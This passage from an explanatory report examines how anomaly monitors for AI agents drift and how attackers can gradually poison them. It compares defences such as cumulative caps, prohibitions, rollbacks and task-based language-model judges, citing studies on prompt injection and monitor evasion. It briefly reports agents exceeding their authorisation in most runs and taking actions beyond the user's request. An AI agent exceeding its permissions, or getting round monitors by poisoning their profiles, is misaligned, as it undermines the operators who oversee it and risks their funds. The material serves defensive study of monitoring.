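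In another simulation, attackers increased the added traffic a little every week. After ten weeks of 2% weekly growth, the original detector missed more than half of the attacks, while ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20%. With faster growth, ANTIDOTE's misses peaked after a few weeks and then declined, because it rejected more and more of the added traffic.

Rubinstein and colleagues ran these weekly tests on simulated traffic whose normal pattern never changed, because the real traffic varied so much that the original detector often did badly from one week to the next even without an attacker. The results therefore don't show whether ANTIDOTE can resist slow poisoning while normal behaviour is also drifting.

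The same idea works for a one-number profile like the one in the previous section. With a median, a run counts only as above or below the centre, so an attacker gains nothing by placing it at the very edge of the accepted range. For benign runs on a bell curve and a radius r of three standard deviations, the results are:

| Effect of poisoning | Average and standard deviation | Median and MAD |
|---|---|---|
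| Shift of the centre, 5% share | 0.05r | 0.02r |
| Shift of the centre, 20% share | 0.27r | 0.11r |
| Share at which the centre never settles | 33% | 45% |
| Widening of the envelope, 5% share | 31% | 6% |
| Widening of the envelope, 10% share | 200% | 13% |

The first three rows assume that the radius is fixed and that attack runs fall on one side. The last two assume that the monitor keeps recalculating the radius and that attack runs fall on both sides.

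A minority of runs, whether legitimate or hostile, has little effect on a median. The converter appears in 12% of runs, so a median would never move far enough to include those runs, however long the operator waited. But when a new model changes every run, the median jumps once more than half of the stored runs come from that model.

### A cap on total movement

The operator can keep a frozen reference, which is a checked copy of the profile that does not update, and restrict how far the live profile may move from it. Suppose the invoice monitor accepts payments of up to 3,000 euros and resets this limit every week to 5% above the largest accepted payment. The operator lets the limit rise by at most 6% a week and to at most 25% above the reference. An attacker then submits one payment a week exactly at the limit, and the monitor accepts it.

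| Week | Proposed limit in euros | Rise since last week | Rise above the reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,150 | 5% | 5.0% | Accepted |
| 2 | 3,308 | 5% | 10.3% | Accepted |
| 3 | 3,473 | 5% | 15.8% | Accepted |
| 4 | 3,647 | 5% | 21.6% | Accepted |
| 5 | 3,829 | 5% | 27.6% | Stopped by the cumulative cap |

The cumulative cap works whatever share of the runs the attacker controls, whereas a slow learning rate like OpenEvoShield's only delays the shift.

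Legitimate growth also reaches the cap eventually. If ordinary invoices raise the limit by 2% a month, the limit exceeds the cap in the twelfth month. A large release exceeds the cap at once. Suppose the company starts to use the agent for office equipment, with invoices of up to 8,000 euros. The limit would have to rise by 180%, so the cap blocks the update, and the monitor flags every invoice above the old limit until somebody approves a new limit. With 30 such invoices a day, a five-day wait for approval causes 150 false alarms.

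Once the operator has approved a change, it is safer to add only that change to the old reference than to save the live profile as the new reference. After the converter's release, for example, the operator would add the new pairs of calls and leave the payment limit at 3,000 euros. If an attacker had already raised the limit to 3,647 euros, saving the live profile would include that rise in the new reference and let the attacker raise the limit by another 25%. An operator who saved the live profile after every release, perhaps twice a week, would have no cumulative cap.

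For profiles made of sequences or rules, the operator can measure distance by checking the same recent runs against both the live profile and the reference, then counting the runs that only the live profile accepts. With a cap of 5%, the converter would need approval on its first day. However, the cap could miss a route that lets a hijacked agent skip the supplier check, because that route might appear in only 0.1% of runs.

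The cap also has to be tight enough to prevent large shifts. In Wang's monitor, for example, the lower limit on weights still lets a warning sign that starts with a weight of 1 lose 95% of its strength.

### Adding up weak evidence within a run

A frozen reference can also help within a single run, where an attack may consist of many steps that each look only slightly suspicious. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested this with a detector that never retrains and has a fixed collection of known attacks for comparison. The detector scores each event in a run, such as a message or a tool's output, from 0 to 1 and flags any event that reaches 0.50.

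Corll then adds up the scores with a cumulative sum, a standard technique for detecting gradual change:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + s_t − k), starting from g₀ = 0.

Here k is the median score of benign events, about 0.43. Ten events that score 0.48 raise the total from zero to 0.5, although none of them would trigger an alarm alone. The total stays at zero if the ten events score 0.42 instead.

The first test had 9 attacks and 40 benign runs. The AUROC was 0.766 for single events, 0.828 for the highest single score in each run, and 0.858 for the highest total reached in a run. The difference between the last two could be chance. The attacks were fairly concentrated, so one event often stood out even without totalling the scores.

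Corll then tested attacks spread over several steps and measured how much the inserted text raised each run's total. For attempts to copy a code repository to an outsider, the AUROC was 0.708. With only four attacks and six harmless controls, that means the totals ranked 17 of 24 attack-control pairs correctly. Two of the controls had higher totals than three of the attacks. For a broader set of actions, such as file downloads, the AUROC fell to 0.167, far worse than guessing. The detector had scored nearly every action at about 0.42, hostile or not, so there was no signal to add up. Corll concludes that accumulation can amplify a weak signal but can't create one.

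The study reports no false positive rate, and its 40 benign runs were too few to establish a low one. The four attacks came from three tasks, and Corll warns that running more models on the same tasks would not add independent evidence.

An earlier formula did much better on a larger test. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) reports that the formula caught 534 of 588 attack conversations (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 benign ones (1.2%). If 1% of conversations were attacks, its precision would be about 43%. The formula relies on written text patterns, and 39 of the 54 missed attacks matched only a single category with a low weight. This fits Corll's conclusion, since the formula did worst when there was little to accumulate from individual turns.

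Neither test involved a profile that updates. Corll's total also resets to zero with each run, so it would not detect poisoning spread over weeks. An operator could instead accumulate distances from a frozen profile across runs, but every legitimate currency conversion would then add to the total until someone updated that profile.

### Rules that learning cannot relax

A fixed prohibition is a rule outside the profile, such as "never pay a bank account that is missing from the supplier records". The monitor checks each run against the rule separately and blocks any run that breaks it, even if the updated profile treats such runs as normal.

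An updating profile can come to treat bad behaviour as normal even without an attacker. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each task four times and measured how often agents exceeded their authorisation. On tasks where an agent did so at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. A profile trained on those runs would treat this behaviour as normal. Voting among periods wouldn't remove it, because it would appear in nearly every period.

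Prohibitions also help with real drift. When the company lowers its limit for unapproved payments, the operator can change the rule that day. The rule needs a record of approvals to check against, because without one it would flag every large payment. Kekatos and colleagues had the same problem with their approval rules.

Someone has to think of each prohibition in advance, so detecting unforeseen attacks still depends on the profile. Prohibitions also depend on the data they check. If an attacker can add a bank account to the supplier records, a payment to that account complies with a rule that allows payments only to listed accounts.

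### Going back to a saved profile

An operator who saves every version of the profile can restore an old one after discovering an attack. Profiles are usually small files, so storing every version costs little. Restoring an old version repairs the monitor but doesn't recover any money the agent has paid out in the meantime.

Choosing which saved version to restore is hard because gradual poisoning has no obvious starting date. The operator can test a run now known to be harmful against each saved version and find the latest one that would have flagged it, but that version may already be partly poisoned. If the attacker's runs began eight weeks ago and the profile first accepted the harmful run last week, the version from two weeks ago would flag it but would contain six weeks of poisoning. If the operator can date the attacker's first run from the logs, they should restore a version saved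 before it.

Restoring an earlier profile also discards legitimate updates. If the restored version is older than the converter, about 120 false alarms a day return until the operator adds the converter again, which is quick if approved changes are kept in a separate list.

Some operators may want the monitor to restore an old profile automatically when false alarms rise, as Kloft and Laskov assumed in one of their proofs. An attacker could exploit this by deliberately causing false alarms. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* describes an attack on a spam filter in which hostile messages making up 1% of the training mail raised the false positive rate to 40%. The filter learned from both spam and legitimate mail, so the figure doesn't apply to a monitor that learns only from accepted runs. But such a monitor also flags more benign runs as its profile moves away from them,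 and an automatic rollback would then erase recent legitimate updates along with the attacker's.

### When the attacker controls most of the inputs

An agent that answers email from the public, or that calls the same outside server in every run, may get most of its input from one attacker. Voting and medians then fail because both treat the most common behaviour as normal. If the attacker's behaviour makes up 60% of the runs and appears in every period, these methods keep it and discard benign runs as outliers. Holding runs back helps only if somebody discovers the attack during the wait. Reviewers can still reject harmful runs, but they will approve harmless ones that together move the profile.

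Only the safeguards that don't depend on the mix of live runs keep working. Controlled tests still provide clean traces if the operator replaces the outside server with a trusted copy. The cumulative cap still limits the total shift, although the attacker can probably move the profile all the way to the cap. The prohibitions still apply. A saved profile is useful only if it dates from before the attack. With these restrictions, the profile changes mainly when a person approves a release, so it is nearly frozen and produces most of the false alarms that a frozen profile would.

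The operator may be able to reduce the attacker's share of the updates by limiting how many runs from one source the profile learns from. Suppose one hostile supplier sends 600 of the day's 1,000 invoices, and 200 honest suppliers send two each. If the profile learns from at most five invoices per supplier, the hostile supplier's share falls from 60% to about 1.2%. This works for suppliers because the company checks each one before adding it to its records. It works badly for public email, where an attacker can easily create new addresses, and it doesn't help against a compromised server that takes part in every run.

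## Would judging actions against the task avoid the problem?

An anomaly-based monitor raises an alarm when an agent does something unusual, but its operator wants to know when the agent does something harmful. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made this objection to network monitors in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between an unusual event and its meaning for the operator, and listed it among the reasons so few organisations used anomaly detection after years of research. The currency converter is an example of this gap, since its calls are new but harmless.

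Agent monitors usually have a written record of the user's request, the agent's purpose and its permissions, something network monitors mostly lacked. They can therefore check whether an action fits that record, whatever the agent did in the past. A monitor that relied on this check alone would have no behavioural profile to go out of date.

### Plans and policies written in advance

*Agent-Sentry* tests two systems that set in advance what an agent may do. CaMeL has a language model turn the user's request into a plan before the agent reads any outside data, and the agent can then make only the tool calls in that plan. Progent checks each call against a written policy on permitted tools and argument values. The test covered seven simulated agents, including one for banking and one for shopping, with tasks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn.

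CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but let only 31% of benign runs succeed. None succeeded for three of the seven agents, because their tasks were too open-ended to plan in advance. Progent blocked 88.4% of attacks and allowed 93.7% of benign runs. On a second, more varied set of tasks, it allowed only 69.2% of benign runs, even though the researchers had updated its lists using benign runs from that set. For the travel agent, the share of benign runs allowed fell from 94.1% to 9.0%.

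Some users asked the office agent to email a colleague named Lily, while in other runs an attacker used hidden text to request an email to the same address. A policy that either permits or forbids the address will let the attack through or break the legitimate tasks. A language model that reads the user's request can tell the two cases apart.

### Harmful actions that fit the request

A fraudster could send the company an invoice that looks exactly like a real supplier's except for the bank account number. If the user has asked the agent to pay the invoice and the agent has permission to schedule payments, the payment fits both the task and the agent's permissions. According to *Agent-Sentry*, the system's own language model would not reliably catch this, because the model checks for instructions to the agent and such an invoice contains none.

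A profile that recorded each supplier's usual account would flag the payment. It would also flag a payment to an honest supplier who had changed banks, so a departure from past behaviour is only a reason for somebody to check.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes another case. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its list_inventory tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls do what the user asked and may cause no errors, but there are unusually many of them.

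### Statistics first, then a language model

The inventory example comes from Google's Agent Anomaly Detection. Google unveiled the product at its Cloud Next 26 conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, and offers it in private preview. It works in up to three steps:

1. Simple statistical models scan every session and pick out the unusual ones, in this case because of the volume and repetition of the calls.
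2. A language model reads those sessions in full and gives a verdict with an explanation. Here it reports systematic scraping, with critical severity and a probability of 95%.
3. If a case needs closer examination, a further layer analyses the individual calls and their parameters.

The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop the call that triggered the alarm. Applications can use the findings to block later calls, but for the invoice agent that may be too late, because the first harmful call could be the payment.

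Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* gives no detection rate, false positive rate or running cost. The download in the inventory example could also be innocent, since an employee might need the catalogue for the annual stocktake.

The two-stage design does reduce the extra work that drift creates for staff. The invoice monitor flagged 124 benign runs a day after the converter's release. If the statistical stage flags the same runs and the language model clears 95% of them, staff see about 6 false alarms a day instead of 124. The language model has to read 124 benign runs a day instead of 5, but its time costs much less than theirs.

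However, the language model can't help with sessions that the first stage lets through. If the first stage learns from live runs, an attacker who has gradually poisoned it can avoid the language model altogether.

### How Agent-Sentry decides

Agent-Sentry puts more weight on where each argument came from. For every action with outside effects, such as a payment or an email, it goes through these steps:

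1. The agent reports the source of each argument, such as the user's request, a trusted contact list or an incoming email. It also reports whether it copied, derived or generated the value.
2. A classifier compares the action and its sources with past runs. The main version uses XGBoost with 17 features to estimate the probability that the action is malicious. It allows the action below 33%, blocks it from 66% upwards, and passes on anything in between.
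3. An allowlist contains recipients, account numbers and other sensitive values from past benign runs. It clears an ambiguous action if the values are familiar and come from trusted sources.
4. A language model compares any remaining action with the user's request. It also checks whether the values came from ordinary content or from a passage that gives the agent orders.

A second version replaces XGBoost with rules built from eleven hand-written detectors. Both versions learn from attacks as well as benign runs, so neither is purely anomaly-based.

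According to its abstract, Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3% of successful injections and allows 95.1% of benign executions. Those figures come from the rule-based version, after the researchers had fitted its rules and allowlist to the same runs they tested it on. They did this because the policies of CaMeL and Progent also draw on the full benchmark. That may make the comparison fair, but the figures give little indication of how Agent-Sentry would perform on new runs.

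| Test | Version | Benign runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted and tested on the same AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs | Rules | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Tested on held-out runs from those benchmarks | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| | XGBoost | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Tested on held-out runs from a larger, generated dataset | Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| | XGBoost | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Fitted to the larger dataset, tested on the benchmarks | Rules | 79.1% | 95.0% |
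| | XGBoost | 64.4% | 90.9% |

The last test most closely resembles drift. The agents, tools and data stayed the same, but the style of the requests changed and some sequences of calls were new. With XGBoost, the share of benign runs blocked rose from 3.6% to 35.6%. The benchmarks have only 126 benign runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the rise is too large to be chance.

The change in request style matters for the invoice agent. Requests in the larger dataset usually state at least one sensitive value, such as the account to pay. The benchmark requests leave all of these values in a file, as in "read payments.txt and pay the bill", and the invoice agent gets its values this way in every run. It would need a classifier trained on its own runs, and that classifier would need retraining on new runs after each change.

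*Agent-Sentry* presents its design as a way to send unfamiliar cases to the language model instead of misjudging them. In this test, it clearly sent too few. A likely reason is that XGBoost can assign high confidence to behaviour it has never seen, and the language model doesn't review the actions XGBoost blocks. On the larger dataset, XGBoost alone decided 96.1% of actions.

The researchers also tried the language model alone on that dataset. With a carefully tuned prompt, it allowed 98.0% of benign runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as good as the full system. The learned layers mainly reduced the average delay per run, from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 seconds. They also gave attackers fewer chances to manipulate the language model, which the researchers consider too fragile to be the only defence.

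### Judging unfamiliar system calls

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) monitors system calls, which Forrest and colleagues profiled in 1996, but uses a language model to judge the unfamiliar ones. It protects software engineering agents, which run commands and edit files on a developer's computer. A tool can do something quite different from its description, and system calls reveal the difference before the tool's action takes effect.

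For each request to open a file, start a program or use the network, AgentBouncer first checks whether the language model has already decided an identical request in the same run. It then compares the request with a fixed list of 60 generally harmless kinds of access, such as running standard system programs, and with any earlier approvals that cover a whole folder.

If none of these applies, the language model judges whether the request is necessary for the user's task and whether it is safe. The less clearly necessary a request is, the surer the model must be of its safety. For example, the model should allow a request to add a line to the file that configures the user's command line if the task is to change where the computer looks for programs, but refuse it if the task is to update a README file.

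The evaluation combined 85 attack goals with four ways of delivering them, such as a malicious tool or a poisoned code repository. The attack success rate fell from 99.4% to 10.6%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved actions that weren't clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere.

On 85 tasks without an attack, AgentBouncer denied at least one request in 3.42% of benign tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed. If a run had 20 tool calls and the denials were independent, half of benign runs would have at least one denial and about 5% would have a failed call. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without protection (72.9% compared with 71.5%).

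Denials do little damage because the program gets an ordinary permission error and can often carry on. For example, if AgentBouncer blocks a file-listing command from looking up the owners' names, the command may show numbers instead. This makes each false alarm less disruptive, which can be as useful as having fewer of them.

AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to an average task, which took a minute without it. Only about eight of the roughly 28,000 requests per task reached the language model.

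Joos and Pradel also ran the system without the language model, so that it refused anything outside the fixed list. No attack succeeded, but AgentBouncer denied requests in 45.7% of benign tool calls, and the agent completed only 8% of its tasks. The comparison is good evidence that a language model can recognise most unfamiliar actions as harmless, although the fixed list isn't a learned profile. However, with the language model, about one attack in ten succeeded.

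### A written statement of purpose

A user's request can fall outside an agent's job, so *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) compares the agent's actions with what the organisation deployed it to do. A language model writes an "Intent Profile", which describes the agent's purpose rather than its habits. The profile covers the agent's mission, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. It is based on company policy, the description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration, in that order of priority.

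In the first test, a language model sorted 887 synthetic interactions with 35 agents into four classes: benign, harmless but outside the agent's job, deliberate misuse, and attack. Its average F1 was 45% with the original policies and configuration, and 79% with the purpose statement. The largest gain was on harmless requests outside the agent's job, where F1 rose from 8% to 76%. The purpose statement drew on the same information as the original documents, so the improvement came from organising it.

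The second test used more than 10,000 recorded AgentDojo runs. The monitor with the purpose statement had an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.909 for AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares actions with the user's request. But its precision at the standard threshold was lower, at 75.9% against AlignmentCheck's 95.9%. Those figures imply that it flagged about 9% of the runs without a successful attack, while AlignmentCheck flagged about 1%. A stricter threshold would probably narrow the gap, since Copty and colleagues report that their monitor did better over most of the range.

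Neither percentage is a false alarm rate for ordinary work, because nearly all the runs without a successful attack contained a failed one. Only 97 were benign, too few to establish a low rate.

In a third test, with simulated responses, Copty and colleagues used the statement to filter the agent's inputs or rewrite its system prompt. Success on benign requests fell from 97% to 91% with filtering and to 94% with the rewritten prompt. They did not measure running costs, but say using a large model on every interaction would be too expensive. They expect a smaller model could do the job.

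### The currency converter under both kinds of monitor

Suppose the company installs the converter on Monday, and a supplier's invoice arrives in dollars. The habit-based monitor flags the run, as before. A language model given the agent's job, which is to pay invoices, can infer why a dollar invoice needs a conversion, and it allows the run on the first day.

That depends on what the purpose statement says. If it permits only "payments in euros" or lists the original four tools, the judge should block all 120 conversions a day until somebody edits the statement. But the operator can prevent this by editing a sentence before the release, while a habit-based monitor needs new runs or tests.

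| Event | Habit-based monitor | Task-based monitor |
|---|---|---|
| First legitimate conversion | False alarm | Passes if the statement allows it |
| Hidden text makes the agent email bank details to an outsider | Caught if the sequence or address is new | Probably caught |
| Convincing fake invoice with a new account number | Caught if the profile includes suppliers' accounts | Probably missed |
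| Honest supplier changes banks | False alarm if the profile includes accounts | Passes |
| Company lowers the limit for unapproved payments | Keeps accepting payments that now break the rule | Catches them once somebody updates the statement |

The third and fourth rows show that neither method can tell the fake invoice from the honest change without outside information. Somebody has to confirm the new account with the supplier.

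### Statements and permissions that go out of date

Copty and colleagues say that an operator must extract the purpose statement again whenever the agent's configuration or the governing policies change, and they expect this to happen infrequently. That seems optimistic for an agent that relies on many outside tool servers, because those servers change often.

A task statement that is too narrow causes false alarms, so somebody will notice the mistake, but one that is too broad causes no trouble until an attacker exploits it. Suppose the company lets the invoice agent issue refunds during a product recall and forgets to withdraw the permission afterwards. A habit-based monitor would start flagging refunds as unusual once they had dropped out of its profile, while a task-based monitor would keep treating them as part of the job.

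Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers on controlling what agents execute. One of the systems, PORTICO, addresses forgotten permissions by issuing temporary ones and withdrawing them as soon as a subtask ends. But all the reviewed enforcement methods assume an honest policy author, and none deals with mistakes in writing the policy.

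The review also mentions a measurement in which agents took harmless actions beyond the user's request at rates of up to 17.1%. A strict task-based monitor would flag these actions even without drift, while a habit-based monitor would learn to treat them as normal, including any that later turned out to matter.

### When the judge changes

A task-based monitor depends on a language model, which its operator or provider will sooner or later replace. The researchers behind *Agent-Sentry* measured how much this can matter by using the language model as the only check:

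| Judge | Benign runs blocked | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-35B, tuned prompt | 2.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5-35B, basic prompt | 18.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, basic prompt | 29.5% | 81.6% |

With 1,000 benign runs a day, these rates would produce 20, 180 and 295 false alarms a day. The basic prompt was deliberately crude, and the smaller model was also older, so an ordinary upgrade should have less effect. Still, the agent's behaviour was the same in all three cases. MCPShield's rejections of benign servers also varied widely with the model.

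Results can also improve when the judge's model changes. When Joos and Pradel switched the judge from GPT-5.6 Luna to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the share of benign tool calls that were denied fell from 3.42% to 0.35%, and fewer attacks succeeded. They changed the agent's model at the same time, so the improvement may not be due to the judge.

A new agent model could also cause false alarms in Agent-Sentry because the agent itself reports where its arguments came from. One of the rule-based detectors gives a warning if the agent labels a sensitive value as copied, derived or generated and that label is new for the argument. A new model might label a value "derived" where the old one labelled it "copied", and set off this detector while performing exactly the same actions.

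A new judge is easier to check than a new behavioural profile. The operator can give the old and new judges the same recorded runs, both benign and harmful, and compare their verdicts within hours, without waiting for new behaviour to accumulate. Because the provider may update the judge without notice, the operator needs to repeat this test on a schedule.

### When saved decisions become a profile

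AgentBouncer deletes the language model's decisions at the end of each run, because access that suits one task may be wrong for another. An operator might still be tempted to keep them, since the eight or so decisions per task take about 25 seconds and many will be the same the next day.

If the monitor saved its decisions, they would amount to a learned profile, and it would accept actions because it had accepted them before. An approval given while the agent was installing software would still apply when the agent was editing a README. A single mistaken approval would become permanent, like the relations that TraceAegis never removes.

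Approvals for whole folders would make this worse. In one test run, a harmless command needed to read a list of processors, and the language model approved reading everything under /sys, the folder where Linux keeps information about the system. A malicious tool later in the run used that approval to read a kernel setting. The damage within that run was negligible, but a permanent approval would have let every later task read the folder.

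Agent-Sentry's allowlist already carries values from one run to the next, and its designers recommend periodic updates with newly observed runs. If those updates include everything the system has accepted, an attacker can gradually poison the list. Automatically clearing only values from trusted sources makes this harder, unless the attacker can also write to one of those sources.

An operator who caches decisions can set them to expire quickly. After a decision expires, the next legitimate use usually only requires the language model to judge the action again, which took AgentBouncer about three seconds. In an ordinary behavioural profile, the next legitimate use after an entry expires causes a false alarm.
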